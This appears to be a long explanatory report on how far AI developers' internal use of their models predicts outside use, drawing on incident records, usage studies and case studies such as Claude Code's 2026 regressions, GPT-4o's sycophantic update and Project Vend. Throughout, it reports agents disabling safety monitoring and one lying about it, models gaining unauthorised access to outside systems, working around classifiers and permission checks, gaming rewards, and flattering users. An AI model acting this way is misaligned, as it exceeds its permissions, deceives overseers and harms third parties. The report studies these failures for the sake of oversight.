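Agents can also cause gaps in the record. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports two internal coding tasks in October 2026 in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring while changing software. In one, the agent falsely told the user that it had not done so. OpenAI found out about both cases. But if an agent did this without anyone noticing, the record would be missing some of the most important sessions, and the measured incident rate could fall because the agents were behaving worse.

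A search of transcripts can easily miss an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and identified three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and was discovered only in August.

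The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. All four happened during evaluation runs, so they don't add to the incident rate for staff work. But a serious incident had been in Anthropic's records for seven months without anyone there knowing about it, and any rate calculated in that time would have left it out.

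### Repairing the failure or its cause

OpenAI concluded that its experience with the long-running model reinforced the value of iterative deployment. No fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so in its view a developer should also give a new model limited real work, watch it closely and be able to stop it. OpenAI also reports that improving its models on the tests it built from incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

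The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but he thinks the company did not fix the main problem. The model wrote openly that it was working around a safeguard when it tried to get private solutions, so Mowshowitz doubts that it had simply forgotten its instructions. He thinks it put the task ahead of both the instructions and what the user obviously wanted. Better memory and closer monitoring may reduce the number of successful attempts, but a more capable model with the same priorities will find unmonitored ways around its safeguards.

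Mowshowitz accepts that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each failure as it appears, he expects the problem to return in a more dangerous form, and he sees a risk of teaching models to hide their misalignment. He also suspects that the known incidents are a biased sample. The models mostly left their sandboxes to deliver finished work, which made the escapes easy to notice, and escapes for other reasons might be harder to spot.

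Events before and after July give his objection some support. In one of the cases OpenAI described in March, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the denial before complying. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of its instructions to the agent and changed them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. The long-running model then showed the same tendency to complete a task at the expense of a restriction, with more persistence. These were different models in different settings, so the cases don't form a measured trend, but the tendency continued after at least one fix.

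Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. After Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview, the model's own behavior led to severe incidents less often, even without a monitor intervening. Neither company found signs that its agents were pursuing aims unrelated to the user's task. The underlying problem may therefore be excessive persistence, which training can reduce, rather than a hidden goal that survives training.

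To find out whether a repair has fixed the cause, a developer needs to measure how often the model makes attempts, including blocked ones, in kinds of situation not used in the repair. OpenAI could sort its incidents into kinds, use some kinds for tests and training, and hold back the rest. If the retrained model also made fewer attempts in the held-back kinds, the repair would probably have changed something general. If it improved only on the kinds used in training, Mowshowitz would be right about that repair.

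Tests built from past incidents can also make progress look greater than it is. Anthropic notes that such tests favour models that fail in new ways. If an old model and its successor each fail in 20 of the same 1,000 situations, but never in the same one, they are equally unreliable. Yet on a test built from the old model's 20 failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one would never fail. Adding the new model's failures to the test corrects the comparison, but the developer first has to discover them through more use.

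Incident-based tests can still help developers compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study in which models that scored better on a test of known misbehaviour also tended to do better in production, although the rates in the two settings did not match. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, even though one might expect them to behave better under test. A developer can therefore use such a test to choose between two versions, but needs to monitor the chosen version in use to learn how often it fails.

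Severity is harder to predict from past incidents than frequency. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low, but acknowledges that some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees that the risk was probably low, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. If this is right, a record of mild incidents is weak evidence that a more capable successor would cause only mild ones, even if it had the same inclinations.

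## How staff and their work compare with other users

Incident and success rates from inside a developer apply to a customer only to the extent that the customer resembles the developer's staff. The two may differ in their tasks, expertise, the damage an error can do, the version of the product they use and their reasons for using it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published large studies of tasks, and Anthropic has published one on expertise. There is far less data on the other differences, and much of what people say about them is inference.

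### Tasks

Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude in Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff. In the survey, 55% used Claude every day to debug, 42% to understand existing code, and 37% to build new features. Anthropic also sorted Claude Code sessions by team. The pre-training team, which helps train new models, used 54.6% of its sessions to build features, often to run extra experiments. The security team used 48.9% of its sessions to understand code. Even non-technical employees used 51.5% of theirs for debugging, for example when they had network trouble.

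This result is partly due to the study's method. Transcripts from a coding agent contain mostly coding, and the survey went to engineers and researchers. If a recruiter asked Claude in a chat window how to turn down a candidate kindly, neither source would include that conversation. Other departments at AI companies have also started using agents since that study.

Outside use is much more varied. Anthropic (2026) classified a million claude.ai conversations from November 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Work accounted for 46% of them, coursework for 19% and personal matters for 35%. About a third involved computing or mathematical tasks. Those tasks made up 46% of use among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API, so these customers resemble Anthropic's engineers more than chat users do.

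In a later edition covering spring 2026, Anthropic reports on conversations in its chat service and in Cowork, its agent for general office work. The share of conversations that are personal rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about emotional problems, medical issues and investments. Only about a sixth of these conversations produce code or other technical work.

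Consumer use of ChatGPT is even less like a software company's workload. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Over the whole sample, about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching and 4.2% concerned computer programming.

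Newer figures come from OpenAI Signals, a programme that classifies a million consumer messages a month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the data up to September 2026. Work made up 32.2% of messages. The largest topic, at 28.1%, was practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and questions about health and fitness. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% in just over two years.

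Some of that fall may come from customers moving their programming to Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers neither Codex nor business accounts, and OpenAI noted in an earlier update that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from the chat service. The classification of messages is also rough. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that Signals puts the share of messages seeking information at 18.3% for June 2025, while the 2025 paper put it at 24% for about the same time, even though both gave the classifier the same instructions. OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy. Even so, an error of six percentage points would be small compared with the difference between a consumer chat service and an engineering department.

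The choice of unit has a larger effect. These studies count messages or conversations, so a recipe counts as much as a new app. In Anthropic's data on work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth of the median, so one app involves at least as much text as 15 explanations. If a developer counted tokens or actions, coding would make up a larger share of outside use, and internal experience would therefore cover more of that use. Counting the people who could be hurt by a wrong answer would have the opposite effect.

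Health is the clearest example of a use that is almost absent from engineering records. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. Each week, one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, sent such a message. Seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours, when it is harder to check an answer with a doctor. Staff presumably ask about their own health too, but published data on their work do not show it.

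Schoolwork and personal advice are also common among outside users and rare in those records. Neither set of data includes use by children, because a developer's staff are adults and both ChatGPT studies leave out people who gave their age as under 18. Even the studies' very large samples therefore cannot show how much children use ChatGPT or what they ask.

Internal use extends beyond software, but mostly into other expert work, so its results don't help much with questions about homework or a divorce. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Claude Mythos 5, a model it launched in June 2026, and found strong drug candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. A candidate is a proxy signal, since most of the work of showing that a drug helps patients comes later. One of the model's hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, received something closer to an outcome signal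 when a laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated it.

Models don't necessarily do worse at the uses staff neglect. In the November 2025 data, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday life and 61% of software requests. But Claude could read only the conversation, so it could not tell whether the help worked.

### Expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests whether professional programmers get much better results from a coding agent than lawyers or biologists do. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more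 than it corrected them.

Expertise here means knowledge of the task. An engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is therefore a beginner, while an accountant who has never used that language is an expert if they know exactly which rules a script has to enforce at the end of the month.

A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap arose because the two groups were doing different things. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times in the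 raw figures.

Success also rose with expertise, mostly at the lower end of the scale. Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, required Claude to judge the session successful and to find hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise had it in 28–33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

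Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software-related jobs had verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software staff, though Anthropic suspects managers may simply be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

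These are all proxy signals, since Anthropic could not see whether anyone kept or used the code. Part of the link between expertise and success may be circular, because Claude rated both from the same transcript, and someone whose session goes smoothly has fewer occasions to look confused. The study also leaves out automated runs with no person involved, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code use.

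Even so, the results suggest that an AI developer's experience with coding applies more to outside professionals than their job titles would imply. A lawyer who knows what a contract checker has to catch may do nearly as well as an engineer. The experience applies less to people who would not recognise a wrong answer. A developer could study this difference internally, because its staff are often beginners at part of their work. At Anthropic, backend engineers have built user interfaces, and non-technical employees have fixed code. Comparing those sessions with work in people's own specialities would give a rough estimate of the difference, although beginners at Anthropic can ask expert colleagues for help.

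Expertise affects the record of errors in two ways. Experts catch more mistakes. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. But experts also provoke fewer mistakes, since they give precise instructions and know which checks to ask for. Suppose the two groups had the following rates:

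| | Expert staff | Beginners outside |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an error | 10% | 20% |
| Errors that the user notices | 80% | 30% |
| Sessions with a noticed error | 8% | 6% |
| Sessions with an unnoticed error | 2% | 14% |

The model makes twice as many errors outside the company as inside, and seven times as many go unnoticed there, but complaint rates would make it seem less reliable inside. If beginners noticed 60% of the errors, they would complain in 12% of sessions, and the model would seem less reliable outside. A developer therefore can't tell from complaint rates alone whether its internal record understates or overstates the model's reliability outside the company. It would need experts to check a random sample of sessions from each group.

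Longer chains of actions further complicate the comparison. An expert's instruction sets off more work before the next check, so it can lead to more errors even if each action is less likely to go wrong. Staff may also become worse at catching errors. Some engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 worried that delegating so much would erode the skills they needed to supervise Claude.

### Are the stakes low?

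Most internal sessions are probably low-stakes. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers tended to give Claude work where mistakes mattered little, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. If a change breaks something, a colleague can usually revert it. The people who lose time to the error work for the company that makes the model, so they have more say over its use than a patient whose hospital has bought it. But no developer has published a breakdown of its internal sessions by how much damage an error could do, so "most" is an inference from the kinds of work staff describe.

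Some internal work can harm people outside the company who never agreed to take part. Code that staff write with Claude runs services that customers depend on. Agents can also reach other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face during an evaluation. After that incident, models still tried to get round restrictions in ordinary staff work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it reported that the model had sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, and had very rarely started other agents with those checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, which is reassuring about its aims, but its actions could still have harmed other people.

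An internal error can also harm development itself, since it might make the next model worse or leave the developer with false beliefs about how safe that model is. In April 2026, Anthropic described a deliberate version of this threat, in which a model with extensive access tampers with its organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. An accidental error in the same work could have a similar effect. If an agent mislabels some of the data for safety training, no customer notices that day, but months later the error could affect the answers that millions of people get.

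Events at Anthropic show how easily faults in training can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several from the first half of the year:

- In February, the company rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had learned to game its rewards, and had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.
- A fraction of training runs had rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning by accident. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.
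- In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game.

Anthropic attributes the accidental training on private reasoning to misconfigurations and messy code that had built up over time. It does not blame code that Claude wrote, so these faults show what an error in this part of the company can do but are not evidence about the quality of Claude's work. The loss was limited to three days because staff noticed the problem and had an earlier version to return to. In other cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training for longer than they should have.

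The two kinds of harm also produce different feedback. Customers complain when a service fails, and companies investigate when they find an intruder. A distorted safety result has no comparable victim to report it, and the people best placed to discover it may be relying on it. Harm to the course of development can therefore be the more serious risk of internal use and also the least likely to appear in incident records.

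Anthropic seems not to regard all internal use of AI as low-stakes. In April it started a company-wide security effort, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual methods of controlling and monitoring access. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

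Although an ordinary bug fix is low-stakes, AI developers also use their models internally for some high-stakes work. That work involves clusters, credentials and training runs, so a hospital would learn little from it about how the model handles a drug dose.

### Product version

Staff and customers may use the same model with different safeguards. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests. When they detected one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The classifiers also looked for distillation, which is using a model's answers to train a competitor. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations with some of these safeguards lifted.

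At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to the older model, Opus, and Anthropic considered Fable and Mythos effectively equal in the rest. But the rate of switching differed greatly between users. Someone planning a holiday would hardly ever have triggered a classifier, while Opus answered most of a biologist's technical questions. Anthropic's own protein designers were using Mythos, so their experience was a poor guide to what outside biologists would get from Fable.

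The gap has since narrowed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

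According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made it less useful, without telling the user, when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier model. Anthropic's researchers, who build frontier models themselves, presumably worked without this restriction. If so, their experience would have overstated how much the public version could help an outside laboratory.

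Anthropic has published examples of its scientists working with Mythos but no breakdown of internal sessions, so it is not known how often staff use each version. In August 2026 the company was still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intended, so even it may not have known exactly how often each version was used.

The versions people use differ in more than their classifiers. Safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so the same weights behaved differently depending on where people used them. Many members of the public also use a smaller model. In the spring 2026 data, 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, then the most capable line of models on general release, compared with only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Staff who have spent weeks using the newest model may know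 little about the one most chat users get.

Staff findings about tendencies in the weights should carry over to Fable better than findings about blocked subjects. If Mythos overstates what a user has authorised while fixing a bug, Fable may well do the same, because a bug fix should not trigger a classifier for biology or hacking.

### Motive

Staff have reasons to want their employer's product to succeed, but it is harder to establish how this affects what they report. Anthropic recruited about half of its 2025 survey respondents through posts on Slack and the rest by messaging 207 people directly, of whom 31% replied. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. The responses were not anonymous, and Anthropic warns that people may have exaggerated Claude's benefits, though it did not measure by how much.

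The same loyalty could make staff better at reporting faults. An engineer who complains about a model may be able to get it fixed, whereas a disappointed customer can just stop using it. Staff who want the product to succeed could therefore report more faults in detail and still judge it too favourably overall.

Few employees seriously attack their own company's model. Some are paid to try, but outside attackers have other aims and as much time as they like. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude, which an employee would have no reason to make. Before releasing Fable 5, it also ran an external competition to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Participants found none in more than 1,000 hours, about half a working year for one person. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one within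 a brief testing period. Even paid attackers can reach different results, and neither result shows what a criminal group working for months would find.

Attackers are interested in a developer's internal systems because its model weights are worth stealing. The developer can learn about such attacks from its own use of AI, but an intruder who wants the weights behaves differently from a customer seeking instructions for a weapon.

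Emotional dependence is another motive that work records would probably miss. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, which would still be about 50 million a day at the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion. Because the figure is based on topic, it includes requests for help with a wedding speech and may leave out messages from someone who talks to the model about football every night out of loneliness.

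Staff understand how their company's models are made and have colleagues to turn to, but they too depend on the models at work. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, and others missed having colleagues come to them for help. No published study compares staff's emotional attachment to models with the public's, so the belief that staff rarely depend on a model for comfort is plausible but untested.

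| Difference | Measured or documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Coursework and personal matters made up 54% of claude.ai conversations in November 2025. Technical help was 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT messages in September 2026. | Internal work contains little health advice or schoolwork, and no use by children. |
| Expertise | In Claude Code, novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or higher expertise in 28–33%. | Staff are more expert than most users at the tasks they record. The effect on reported errors could go either way. |
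| Stakes | Internal work affects customers' services, security and the training of new models. | Most sessions are low-stakes. The worst harm may be to later models. |
| Product version | Fable and Mythos share the same weights. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to an older model at launch. | Staff work without public safeguards more often than customers do. |
| Motive | Outsiders have tried to distil Claude on a large scale. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. | Staff want the product to succeed, and rarely attack it in earnest or depend on it emotionally. |

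## Cases where internal and outside use gave different answers

Sometimes a developer's staff and its customers use much the same product at the same time and reach different conclusions about it. These natural experiments can show which differences between the two groups matter, though several differences usually occur together.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that it had got worse. Anthropic started investigating early that month, but at first neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights had not changed, and customers who used it through the API were unaffected.

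| Change | In effect | What Anthropic saw internally | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| A bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Nothing, in code reviews, tests or staff use | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, and usage limits that ran out early |
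| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | No decline in several weeks of testing | No distinct symptom that Anthropic describes |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

When Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium", staff and users disagreed mainly about whether shorter waits were worth a small loss of quality. Anthropic made the change because the model sometimes thought for so long at "high" that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted the loss of quality but could not measure how much users would mind it. Most users stayed on medium, even though they could switch back and Anthropic added notices to remind them. Their settings alone might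 have suggested that they were content, but their written complaints showed otherwise, and Anthropic reversed the change.

The memory bug is a clearer case of a fault that internal use did not reveal. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and removes them after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the servers had to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

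To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session. Because of the bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic believes the deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cache, which would explain why users reached their usage limits early.

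The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that opens a new session and runs straight through would miss it. Anthropic's staff presumably do leave sessions idle that long, but two other things hid the bug from them. One was an experiment with message queuing that ran only on the servers staff used. The other was an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

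Suppose one session in five goes idle for an hour, and the display change suppresses the bug in nine out of ten of those. The bug would then show up in one session in 50, and an engineer who checked 20 random sessions would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic introduced the limit on replies because Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's own. The line limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7,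 and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic does not state how many tests it ran. With enough tests, one will show a drop by chance, though this is less likely when two models show it on the same test.

Staff could hardly have noticed a drop of that size. If the success rate falls from 80% to 77%, an engineer who gives the agent 50 tasks can expect one or two extra failures, which are easy to attribute to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, a developer would need about 2,900 tasks with the instruction and as many without it. The staff of a large developer produce that many sessions quickly, but the sessions can be used to detect the difference only if the company assigns the instruction at random and records the results. An internal test did find the fault in this case, but only because outside complaints had prompted the search.

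Internal use that finds no problems can also make a company slow to believe its customers. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic was still blaming the complaints on the effort setting a week before its full explanation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic denied reducing quality to save computing power.

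The outside evidence was hard to interpret too. The head of one security firm told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things, and a comparison of models could easily miss a fault in the software around them. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files was more useful. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing straight away. As InfoQ notes, Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic described.

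### Putting staff on the public version

Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, instead of the version for testing new features. It also promised to test every system prompt change broadly and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. Using the public build would have removed the staff-only experiment that helped hide the memory bug, but not the display change, which hid the bug on the public build too.

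There is little evidence on whether the promise has had an effect. Anthropic has not published the share of staff on the public build before or after April. In July, the software developer Simon Willison interviewed two members of the Claude Code team. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that the team still gave new features first to staff and some early customers. An internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack, was producing 65% of the product engineering team's code changes, so much of that team's work went through a tool that may have differed from the one customers had.

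The team had also begun to turn user complaints into tests. One complaint was about an agent that finishes two parts of a five-part task and then asks whether to continue. Tests like this could help even if staff use a different version from customers, because they are based on customers' complaints. But the team releases a feature only if enough staff keep using it, so a feature that would help beginners but bore Anthropic's engineers might never reach the public.

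OpenAI had tried a similar remedy in 2025, after complaints about Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that the company moved all internal use to the same setup as outside traffic while it investigated, and that it found no single large cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a fault in how Codex ran other programs, which had been in the public version since 1 October 2025. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. By then the fault had been there for 100 days, including the period when staff were on the public setup. Evidently, staff who use the same software as customers can still fail to notice its faults or to trace a vague slowdown to its cause.

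### GPT-4o, April 2025

In an older case, some insiders had better information, and a test with outside users was misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model and felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI decided that the users' favourable reactions outweighed the testers'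 impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the training. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on approval will become more agreeable and also do better in the test.

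The gap came from the kind of signal used, not from a difference between staff and customers, since the users in the A/B test were members of the public. A thumbs-up rates one reply, while the harm from a model that encourages someone's anger may build up over many conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI recognised the problem after monitoring usage and feedback for two days following the full release. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about another day.

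Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers depends on how often they are right, not only on how this update turned out. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the good ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a serious flaw is about 23%. That is more than double the original 10% and enough to justify a week of closer examination, though most of the updates they doubted would still be fine. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had misgivings about updates that turned out well.

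The testers were also trying the model out rather than depending on it. An employee who talks to it for an afternoon may notice an odd tone without learning how the model affects someone who asks it about a failing marriage every evening. OpenAI also learned from outside use how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it called one of its biggest lessons from the episode. It had seen less of this a year earlier, and such advice had not been a main focus of its safety work.

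OpenAI had been researching emotional reliance, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, so it began adding one that did. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early and give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe a problem in their own words, which a rating button doesn't allow, though they may not be typical users.

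### Project Vend

Staff can also act as customers. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with real goods and real money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People handled the deliveries and filled the shelves.

The first month, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went badly. Staff talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and a craze for tungsten cubes led it to buy metal that it sold below cost. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

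For the next phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and added another agent as its chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes what happened when Anthropic let the newspaper's reporters try both set-ups in November.

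| Customers | Model and set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | Claude Sonnet 3.7, working alone | Lost money over about a month |
| Anthropic staff | Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better tools and a chief executive | Few loss-making weeks |
| Journalists | Sonnet 3.7, working alone | Gave away nearly all its stock and was over $1,000 in the red |
| Journalists | Sonnet 4.5, with a chief executive | Held firm for a while, then gave everything away |

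The newer set-up looked close to a working business when Anthropic's staff used it, but it collapsed within about two weeks in the newsroom. One reporter had shown it forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. Claudius recognised that the document was probably fake, but after some discussion both agents accepted it.

The improvement in Claudius's profits at Anthropic reflects less demanding customers as well as a better agent. Anthropic reports that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which helped the business, and that it brought in the reporters because internal attempts to trick the agent had slowed. A developer could separate the two effects by having new testers use the old and new versions at the same time.

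The number of customers mattered too. The older version refused to order a PlayStation when only a handful of journalists were in its Slack channel, but agreed to order one after nearly 70 had joined. If each person has a 5% chance of finding a successful trick in a given week, the chance that at least one person finds one is 23% with five people and 97% with 70. One success was enough to make everything free for everybody. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that heavy use may also have made the agent lose track of its goals by creating a long message history.

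The comparison is imperfect because the newer version in the newsroom could place orders of up to $80 without approval, whereas at Anthropic a person had to be involved in every purchase. The reporters also had a story to write, and chaos made a better story than a well-run shop.

These trials provide outcome data that engineering work rarely provides. A shop's accounts show whether it made money, and its customers have interests that conflict with the agent's. The shop also exposed gaps in the agents' knowledge of the law. The agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius later offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

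But staff are unusual customers. In the first phase, they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, which most customers would not do. They also knew how language models work, could get free drinks from a fridge next to the shop, and stepped in when a joke was about to become a legal problem. Their attacks make ordinary sales look riskier than they are. Fraud, however, looks less dangerous than it is because staff acted with goodwill, whereas a thief would keep the goods and wouldn't explain the trick afterwards.

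### Later trials

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that no human approved anything until people met to exchange the goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

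Haiku, the weaker model, got worse deals than Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

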